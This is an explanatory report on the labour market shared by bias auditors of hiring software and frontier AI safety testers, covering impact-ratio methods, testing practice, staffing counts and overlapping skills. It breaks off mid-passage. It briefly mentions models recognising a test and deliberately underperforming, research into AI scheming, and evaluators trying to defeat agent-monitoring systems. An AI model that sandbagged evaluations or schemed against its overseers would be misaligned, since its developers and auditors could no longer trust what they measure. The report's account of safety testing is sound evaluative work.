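# Competition for qualified auditors between algorithmic-fairness audits and frontier AI safety testing

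## What do bias auditors and frontier-safety testers do?

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, done so that others can hold that organisation to account. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call an assessment an audit only if the people doing it are separate from the team that engineered the system. They describe four usual stages: identifying what harm to look for, setting a standard, measuring the system against it, and reporting to people who can act on the result.

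Bias auditors and frontier-safety testers do quite different work. Bias auditors test whether an automated decision tool, such as software that ranks job applicants, produces unequal outcomes for groups such as sexes or races. In frontier-safety testing, outside testers examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They also examine the safeguards that developers have put around these models. Companies and lawmakers increasingly want both kinds of work, and whether the same people could do both depends first on what each involves.

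### A bias audit, from applicant records to published summary

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to an employer that uses software to decide who gets an interview. A bias auditor starts with records of each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and whether the software selected them.

| Group | Applicants | Put forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
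| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool puts forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group, here 20% divided by 30%.

Under a long-standing rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule appears in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work. The ratio for women in the example is 0.67, and to reach 0.80 the software would have had to put forward 48 women instead of 40. The rule is only a screen. According to EEOC (2024), a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. With the example's 400 applicants, a standard test of two proportions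 gives a z-score of about 2.3, so chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifty. If six of 20 men and four of 20 women had got through, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would often produce a gap that size.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to do this arithmetic in the audits of hiring software that the city's Local Law 144 requires. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

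The city's worked example shows why the combinations of sex and race matter. Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.979, but Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17, have a ratio of 0.789 against white men, the most-selected group. Because the group is so small, one more selection would raise its ratio to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, if the published summary gives the reason.

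The data normally come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool theirs. If there are too few data for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor may use test data but must explain how they were generated. The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, listing the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was not recorded. The auditor doesn't have to run the software, since a spreadsheet of past outcomes is enough.

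The ratio is easy to calculate, but the choices made beforehand can each change it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by staff of BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits, lists these choices: what exactly counts as the tool, which dataset represents it, how the company learned its applicants' race and sex, and whether "selected" should mean getting an interview or a job. The paper also notes that New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met the audit requirement, though it may still be liable under discrimination law.

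### A frontier-safety test, from threat to judgement of risk

Frontier-safety testing has no single number like the impact ratio and no official worked example. For example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, can do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

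A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers start from a threat, such as a person with little training using a model to break into a company's network. They split the attack into the steps an attacker must complete: finding an exposed machine, spotting a flaw in it, writing code that exploits the flaw, moving on to other machines, and getting the data out unnoticed. They then build tasks around these steps. For instance, they may set up a sealed-off imitation network with a planted flaw and put a secret string of characters on its innermost machine. If the model returns the string, it has broken into that machine. Human specialists may attempt the same tasks to show how difficult they are.

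Next the testers give the model a command line and other tools and let it attempt the task, usually many times. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Which of the two figures matters more depends on whether a real attacker could fail nine times without anyone noticing, which can't be determined from the model's score.

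A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. So testers rewrite the instructions, supply better tools, allow more time, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks or ask the developer for a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. They call this elicitation. It has no natural end point, so they stop when they judge that more effort would add little or when their time with the model runs out.

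Testers then read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during each attempt, to learn why it succeeded or failed. A model can look incompetent because a tool was broken, because it refused the task, or because it recognised the test and held back. An apparent success may have relied on a shortcut that the task's designers overlooked and that would not exist in a real network.

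The testers then judge how much the abilities they saw would help a real attacker, beyond what that attacker could already do, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. They may attack those safeguards by looking for wordings that get a forbidden answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating any AI audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption decides who carries the burden of proof. This fits bias audits better than frontier-safety testing, since a statistician can work out how large a gap a given number of applicants would reveal. In frontier-safety testing, if the model is presumed safe, the testers must demonstrate danger. If it is presumed dangerous, someone must show that it lacks an ability, and no formula converts hours of elicitation into confidence that the ability is absent.

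### Testing a model and auditing a company's controls

The work described so far is testing, which means measuring what a system does. Auditing a company's controls instead means checking whether the company has the rules, responsible people and records it claims to have, and whether staff follow the rules. This is part of assurance, the broader practice of checking an organisation's claims and controls against stated criteria and reporting the result.

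Both fields include people who run tests and people who check evidence from tests run by others. Lam and colleagues base their own bias audits on checking evidence. The client tests its tool and submits documents. The auditor reviews them, interviews staff, may watch an employee repeat a calculation, and publishes an opinion. Besides impact ratios, the audit criteria require the client to name a party accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes, show that this party has the power to change the product, and produce an assessment of how bias might arise. New York's law requires none of these three additional steps. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves are too involved to judge them impartially, though they concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. They disclose that their employer sells the kind of audit they recommend.

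On the frontier side, METR prototyped an approach in which developers tie their planned safeguards to the measured abilities of their models, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. A control auditor can use such a policy to check whether the company ran the required tests before release and whether somebody with the authority to delay the release saw the results. The auditor can also check who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what happens when an employee reports an incident. The evidence comes from access logs, minutes and interviews.

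Testing an AI system and checking its developer's records are separate jobs, and neither can replace the other. Cen and Alur favour "black-box" access, in which the auditor queries a system and records its answers, as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but they accept that it cannot show whether developers follow good practice. A company with immaculate records may also have a dangerous model. The two jobs need different skills, so an engineer who can build an imitation network may not know how to sample a company's records, and an experienced assurance accountant may be unable to run the model. Any count of "AI auditors" that combines the two jobs will overstate how many people can do each.

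### Where the two practices came from

Bias auditing grew out of American civil-rights law. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to much of that tradition, traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade such practices even without intent to discriminate. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines required employers to validate any selection procedure that had an adverse impact, for example by showing that test scores predicted job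 performance, and relied on psychologists' professional standards for how to do so.

That federal basis is now weakening. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects alone and so push them towards decisions based on race. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules at the end of July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind them as well. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule projected for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The statute remains, so workers and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal effects. New York's formula also survives because the city wrote it into its own rule, but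 that rule takes its racial categories from a federal reporting form that the EEOC proposes to abolish.

Auditing also grew out of the work of outside researchers who tested products uninvited. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial software that classifies faces by sex. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is most concerned with the study's effect on official testing. The US government's standards institute had regularly tested face-recognition products, but before *Gender Shades* it had not measured differences between demographic groups. As a result, it missed for years that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

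Frontier-safety testing is much younger. In 2022 OpenAI began giving outside specialists access to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. One team, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. That team later became METR. The methods came more from computer security, where firms have long paid people to attack their systems, than from employment law, and they had no counterpart to *Griggs*. The testers worked by agreement with developers, who controlled access to unreleased models.

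### Who counts as qualified

New York's rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the matters within the audit. It disqualifies anyone who helped make, distribute or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the companies concerned. It does not require a degree, examination or licence. One submission in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* urged the city to set clear professional standards for auditors, but the final rule contains none. Some training courses exist, but Lam and colleagues report that auditors learn largely on the job and have to rely on their own judgment in difficult cases.

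Researchers use different terms for an auditor whom a software vendor hires for a bias audit. Raji and colleagues would call this auditor a third party. Cen and Alur would say "external", since they reserve "third-party" for people the company has not hired. Birhane and colleagues would say "internal", because a contract links the auditor to the vendor. Here "third-party auditor" means a person or body independent of both the developer and the user of the system, whoever pays the fee.

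Frontier-safety testing also developed without a common examination or licence. Testers earn their standing by publishing work and by being given access by developers. This is some evidence of competence, but it hardly gives newcomers a standard to study for.

A shortage of either kind of AI auditor would be hard to detect. A government can count licences to check whether it has enough accountants, but no such register covers bias auditors or safety testers. A shortage also might not leave posts empty, because firms could meet a surge in demand by doing less thorough audits. Lam and colleagues warn that little stops an auditor from making audits easy to pass. But some people who can calculate an impact ratio and defend the choices behind it can also write code and design experiments, and a frontier-safety organisation might well want to hire them. If a new law leads many employers to seek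 bias auditors, or many AI developers to seek safety testers, the effect on the other field will depend on how many people have both sets of skills and who can afford to hire them.

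## How many people do this work, and who employs them?

Roughly 170 people do technical work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the UK's AI Security Institute, four of the best-known external testers of frontier models. The best evidence for bias auditing is a count of published work, in which researchers found 44 audit reports by 11 auditors from the first 16 months of New York City's audit law. Both fields employ more people than these figures cover, but the numbers are small enough that a few people changing jobs could matter.

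### Frontier-safety testers

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). That fits METR's November staff page, which lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, as well as leaders and policy staff.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but could not find enough people. Companies, government bodies and religious groups have asked it for help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study. Both accounts come from METR itself, and the size of the shortage depends partly on its hiring standards.

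Apollo Research is about the same size. It studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In July 2026 its team page showed about 37 staff, not counting directors and advisers, and 27 of them had the title "member of technical staff". A job advertisement from around the same time, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, gives a team of about 35 in London and elsewhere in Europe. Three more people were working in a new San Francisco office in May.

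Only some of Apollo's technical staff test models. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations have become the research team's second priority, after work on how scheming arises. Another team builds monitoring software for companies that use coding agents. In January 2026, Apollo changed from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It still tests frontier models with their developers, but its team page doesn't show which staff do this and which build the software.

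Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds tools for understanding and evaluating AI systems. Its job advertisement *Operations Generalist* (29 April 2026) sought someone to help run the organisation as it grew "from 15 to 30+ employees". An undated company profile, Built In SF's *Transluce*, lists 20 employees.

The UK government is the largest employer with a published staffing figure. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, though some may have since left. Few of them are likely to be bias auditors, because the government announced in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

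The American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official page under the new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes work on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons but gives no staff number. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the centre "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

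| Employer | Type | Staff | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | 35 | August 2026 | 金融界 |
| METR, technical staff only | Nonprofit | 25 listed | November 2026 | METR |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | About 37, including 27 technical | July 2026 | Apollo Research |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | 15 | April 2026 | Transluce |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | More than 100 technical recruits | Undated, online in October 2026 | AISI |
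| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Government | "Tiny", no number | November 2026 | ABC News |

If all 15 people at Transluce count as technical, the table includes about 167 technical staff. This is only a rough guide to the field's size, because it includes researchers who rarely test a model and omits other testers, such as those at the evaluation company EquiStamp and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI invited to investigate a security incident alongside METR. If three of METR's 25 listed technical staff left, it would lose 12% of them.

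The organisations also depend on one another. METR works with the UK institute, belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency, and has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI. A government that wants more testing may turn to the same 35 people as another government or an AI company.

None of these figures includes people who test models inside AI companies. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that most frontier-safety expertise is inside those companies. This is a judgement rather than a count, but if it is right, the companies that outsiders test are also the main employers of testers. The article also argues that independent verification has enough technical talent, and points to organisations such as METR. Barnes says METR lacks talent. They could both be right if there are enough experts but most already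 work for the companies that METR assesses.

Testing is also limited by access to the models, which more staff would not fix. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with an unreleased model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If several teams share that connection, a team that doubles its staff can't run twice as many tests.

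Cost also limits testing. EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, said that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because companies admit testers voluntarily. Given these constraints, a shortage of testing is poor evidence that there are too few testers.

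### Bias auditors and their published work

New York City kept no public register of the audits that Local Law 144 requires, so anyone who wanted to count them had to search for them. *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and other researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, describes a search that began when the law took effect in July 2023 and took hundreds of hours over the next 18 months.

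The team looked through employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies. They also searched auditors' websites, used search engines, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They had to drop one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly.

By early November 2024 the researchers had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They counted each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit, so one report could include several. Thirty-one organisations had posted the reports, which covered tools from 22 vendors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were among these organisations, or around ten companies.

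Eleven auditors had done the work, and three of them accounted for more than half of the 44 reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each accounted for 20% (about nine reports), and BABL AI for 16% (about seven). The remaining 19 or so came from the other auditors, including some whom the researchers could not identify. These are shares of reports, and a firm's share of the 116 audits may be quite different.

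The search method may also have affected the shares. Finding one audit on an auditor's website sometimes led the researchers to several others by the same auditor. This favours firms that display their clients' audits over firms that leave publication to the client.

The total is almost certainly too low, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. They could find only public audits and expected to have missed some of those. An earlier search by Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 13 reports. Wright's team pointed out that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so the absence of an audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Gerchick and colleagues also knew of no enforcement action by the city, and without enforcement, employers have little reason to commission an audit they do not want.

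But the number of published audits overstates the amount of work behind them if one analysis serves several employers. The researchers found identical results in reports from different employers and called them "silent duplicates". Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on interview software from HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legitimate, because the law lets employers pool their data.

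Repeat audits may also take less work than first ones. The law requires a new audit within a year if an employer keeps using a tool. Of the 25 reports the team found for 2023, 13 were followed by another in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

New York's law alone may not occupy many auditors. The 44 reports published in 16 months amount to 33 a year. If each took one auditor four weeks, a figure invented for illustration, and an auditor worked 44 weeks a year, three people could produce them all. If the true number of reports were ten times as high, it would take 30 people. Audits that companies commission for other laws or for private use would add to this.

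Such a calculation also assumes that every audit gets the same care, and the published ones did not. About 75% of the reports used real hiring records, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell what the rest used. Some of the test data had little connection with how the tool worked. In at least one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

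By the city's definition, the impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Most of these high ratios came from the way DCI combined results from different sources. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio fell below the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

Missing data were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The researchers calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

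In the earlier example, the software put forward 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men. The pool might also include 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 250, or 16%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 out of 250, or 36%. The men's rate is 30%, so if all 50 were women, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.20.

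When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor can meet the law's requirement by stating how many applicants lack these data. Finding out who those applicants are, or how much they might change the result, would take longer, so stricter rules could raise the demand for auditors even if the number of audits stayed the same.

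### The UK's 524 assurance companies

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and puts their total employment at about 12,500 people, an average of 24 per company. That workforce is more than 70 times the combined technical staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the UK institute. In 2024 the companies had a gross value added of about £1.01 billion, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it.

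The comparison is a poor guide to the supply of auditors, because the UK government defines assurance very broadly. Its definition covers any way of measuring, evaluating or communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including bias audits, performance tests, risk assessments and software tools for managing AI. The developers and users of an AI system can also carry out assurance themselves. Only third-party firms could supply an independent audit, and they make up "a relatively small portion" of the market, according to the roadmap. The roadmap estimates that 161 assurance firms are based in the UK.

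The sector's total of 12,500 people doesn't show how many can do fairness audits or frontier safety tests. Even a third-party firm's staff may include salespeople, lawyers, software developers and managers as well as auditors. Someone who writes a company's AI policy also counts towards the total, but may not know how to choose the data for a bias audit or build a sealed-off network for a cyberattack test.

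UK assurance providers told the government that they had difficulty finding people with the full range of skills, which can include machine learning, law, and knowledge of AI governance and technical standards. A sector can employ thousands of people and still be short of people who combine these skills. The British total also can't simply be scaled up to the world, because the UK's assurance market is larger relative to its economy than those of the US, Germany and France, according to the UK government.

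A count of AI auditors should not include a large firm's whole workforce. The British Standards Institution, for example, tests algorithms and datasets using an international standard on measuring bias, but its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people do that testing. If 20 of an accounting firm's 10,000 employees audit AI systems, the firm should add 20 to the count.

### The missing counts

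A complete count would also include the EU AI Office staff who assess frontier models, the people who audit AI at accounting, cybersecurity and consulting firms, and the staff of bias-audit firms such as Holistic AI, DCI, BABL AI, ORCAA and Eticas. These totals leave them out. For each employer, the useful figure would be the number of people who do the work, with testers listed separately from those who audit a company's controls.

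The most important missing figure is the number of people who work in both fields, which nobody appears to have counted. Without it, nobody can calculate the overlap share, the proportion of auditors in one field who could do the other field's work without long retraining. That share can differ by direction. In a hypothetical workforce of 300 bias auditors and 170 frontier-safety testers, if a tenth of each group could do the other's work, testing organisations would have 30 potential recruits, equal to 18% of the existing testers, and 17 testers could move to auditing hiring software.

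The most visible job moves are between AI companies, governments and testing organisations. Barnes came to METR from OpenAI, and the UK institute's recruits include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance at Transluce, previously led the US centre. These moves change who employs the experts but not how many there are. The prominent examples are too few to establish how often people join these organisations from bias auditing.

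METR and Apollo together list 52 technical staff. A researcher could trace their earlier jobs to see how many had worked on bias audits, but this would miss bias auditors who applied unsuccessfully and those who could do safety testing but never applied.

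## Do the two kinds of audit need the same people?

The two kinds of audit need only some of the same people. Bias auditors and frontier-safety testers both have to know statistics, write clearly, and get information from companies that may not want to share it. But bias audits also need people who understand employment discrimination, while frontier-safety tests need software engineers, often working with specialists in computer security or biology. Reviewing a company's controls is the job that people could most easily do in both fields.

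The entries below are judgements drawn from published audits, job advertisements and interviews with auditors.

| Task | Bias audit | Frontier-safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on outcomes | Essential, to compare groups | Essential, to estimate how often a model succeeds |
| Discrimination law | Needed to choose the groups and interpret a low ratio | Rarely needed |
| Industrial psychology | Needed to show whether a hiring test predicts job performance | Rarely needed |
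| Interviews with affected people | Optional, and not part of New York's law | Optional, but useful in studies of AI's effects on users |
| Machine-learning engineering | Not needed for past hiring records, but needed to test a language model directly | Essential |
| Cybersecurity | Needed only to protect applicants' data | Essential for hacking tests and for checking who could steal a model |
| Biology | Not needed | Essential for tests related to biological weapons |
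| Review of internal controls | Some auditors add it to the ratios | Needed to judge a developer's safeguards |
| Report writing | Essential | Essential |

Even the tasks that both audits share can require different training. Both use statistics, for example, but a bias auditor usually has to work with a fixed set of hiring records, while a safety tester can often run the model again to get more data.

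### The people who audit hiring software

The most detailed evidence on bias auditors comes from New York. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues report on interviews, held between July 2023 and January 2024, with 17 people who worked with the city's hiring law. They sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and other interviewees' recommendations.

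Eleven of the 17 interviewees provided audits. Six of them had a background in data science or software engineering. The other five came from quantitative social science, labour economics and litigation, ethics, or a mix of AI governance, management and occupational psychology. The six interviewees who did not provide audits included people who prepared companies for audits and one who certified audits done by others. None of the 17 had a listed background in cybersecurity or biology.

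The researchers' main finding was that much of an auditor's work is managing relations between the parties. New York's law requires employers to get an audit, but the software vendor often holds the data. The auditor then has to persuade the vendor, which has no duty under the law, to hand over records that may be confidential. In a preprint of the study, *Auditing Work* (2024), one auditor recalled having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Two others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and clients had kept them from data they needed.

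Clients could be difficult too. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half the US population is. An auditor who accepted that assumption could produce a worthless result even with correct arithmetic.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some wrote the audit report and nothing else. Others also advised clients on how to reduce bias, which two interviewees thought an independent auditor should never do. Several sold broader help with AI governance or with preparing for European AI laws, and two of them found this more lucrative than only helping with audits. Bias auditors who move into this broader work will spend more time on company policies and records, which frontier-safety work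 also involves.

The sample of 17 people is small, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The large consulting firms are missing because they weren't auditing under New York's law at the time. Still, the sample covers a good share of a very small field, since Gerchick and colleagues later found only 11 auditors behind the city's published reports.

### What employers ask for

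Testing organisations put engineering first in their job advertisements. In its March listings, METR (2026) mainly sought people to run and improve its evaluations, and said the work depended much more on software engineering and getting research done than on research science. Its later advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, requires strong software engineering, speed, and attention to detail, including the ability to spot errors in transcripts of a model's work.

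The same advertisement lists writing, project management and communication with outside contacts as "nice to haves". Dealing with outside parties is hardly optional for bias auditors in New York. But the jobs differ less than this comparison implies, because METR also expects the person it hires to explain results to different audiences and coordinate with AI companies and regulators. It is willing to hire a good engineer who is still learning to do this.

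A bias auditor may spend years defending impact ratios to lawyers without needing to pass a coding test, and one without engineering experience might not get far in METR's selection process. According to METR's *Careers* page, hiring usually involves some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office.

Some of METR's vacancies would not attract bias auditors. In March it sought an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure to run many thousands of software containers at once. These containers are the isolated environments in which tests take place. It listed familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus. For this job METR competes with companies that run large computer systems. Another vacancy, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, is connected with METR's new practice of placing researchers inside AI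 companies. These embedded assessors are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. They investigate incidents and try to defeat the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents.

The UK's AI Security Institute recruits more widely. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post, which closed in September 2026, is a specialist job in a team that works on chemical and biological risks. But its Societal Impacts team, which studies how frontier models may help criminals, undermine trust in information or harm users' mental health, draws on social science as well as machine learning. Applicants for that team's *Research Engineer* post must write good Python code, know enough about machine learning to follow recent papers, and understand AI's effects on society. A specialism in economics, criminology or another social science is desirable.

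DCI Consulting, one of the two firms with the most published New York audits, hires from a different profession. Its *Leadership Team* page describes a division of industrial psychologists and labour economists led by Eric Dunleavy, who has a doctorate in industrial psychology. An advertisement online in August 2025, *HR Senior Consultant or Associate Principal Consultant (Remote)*, was for a post in that division's employee selection and assessment practice. The firm's main services include validating hiring tests, analysing pay for signs of discrimination and supplying expert witnesses. An engineer from METR would have little preparation for being cross-examined on whether a hiring test predicts job performance.

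Some bias-audit jobs are less specialised. *Junior Auditor*, an advertisement also online in August 2025, lists work on an algorithmic-auditing team that includes data collection, statistical and qualitative analysis, and reporting. A new graduate with those skills could plausibly choose either field, so employers may compete more directly for beginners than for senior staff.

### What a full frontier audit would need

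So far the comparison has been with testing, but some researchers want frontier auditors to examine the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as one in which independent outsiders check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that the company does not publish.

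The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Unequal treatment of groups is not among the examples. The audit would look beyond the model because a favourable test of one product can mislead. A company may guard its public chatbot well but leave the model's weights exposed, or it may use a more dangerous model internally that outsiders never see.

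Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means readers can be more confident in the audit's conclusions, whether these are good or bad for the company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system, read selected documents, interview key staff | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
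| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, remove safeguards, compare policies with records of decisions | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors if needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, and monitor changes continuously | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body | Several million dollars a year |
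| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception, inspect hardware, make unannounced visits | Accredited lead auditors, many subcontractors and probably governments | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would be taking much of what the company said on trust. At AAL-2, auditors should be able to catch carelessness and selective reporting, though probably not a determined fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, but still relies on the monitoring equipment working. AAL-4 is for cases where an audit's readers suspect the company would cheat if it could, and might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

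The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable and said AAL-2 might follow by the middle of the year. It calls its cost figures very uncertain.

Higher levels require more people who can review controls, but also more technical specialists. At AAL-2, auditors read release checklists, interview staff in several departments and check whether decisions followed company policy. Someone who has examined how an employer governs its hiring software could learn to do this. But AAL-2 auditors also investigate whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, partly by looking at its internal workings. At AAL-4, the team would need experts in cryptography and computer hardware, who, like biologists, are hard to find in bias-audit firms.

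Brundage and colleagues want every audit to combine deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They do not expect one person, or even one organisation, to have all these skills. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the audit and could hire subcontractors from law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security. They also propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for different specialities.

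The proposed independence rules could make outsiders more valuable. Many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and the rules would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit. Former employees could still contribute as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. The lead role might then be open to someone with long auditing experience and no history at an AI company, provided that person understood the technical evidence well enough to take responsibility for it.

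In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, similarly divides the workforce into technical evaluators, who understand models and how people might attack or misuse them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Desai thinks that AI assurance needs both and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

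Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial reason to argue that technical evaluators are not enough. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which have the opposite interest, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, but that paper also includes accountants and lawyers on the audit team. Because the two sides would compete for the same contracts, their agreement is better evidence than either view alone.

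A client can buy both kinds of expertise together even if no individual has both. Desai points to a new joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established way of examining company controls with quarterly technical tests. The number of firms that sell both services would therefore be a poor measure of how many workers could do both jobs.

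### Where the work overlaps

Testing a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for bias takes more of a safety tester's skills than a typical New York audit does. If an employer wants to use one to read CVs but has no past decisions to analyse, an auditor could write a program that gives the model 500 CVs, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name, and asks whether to offer an interview.

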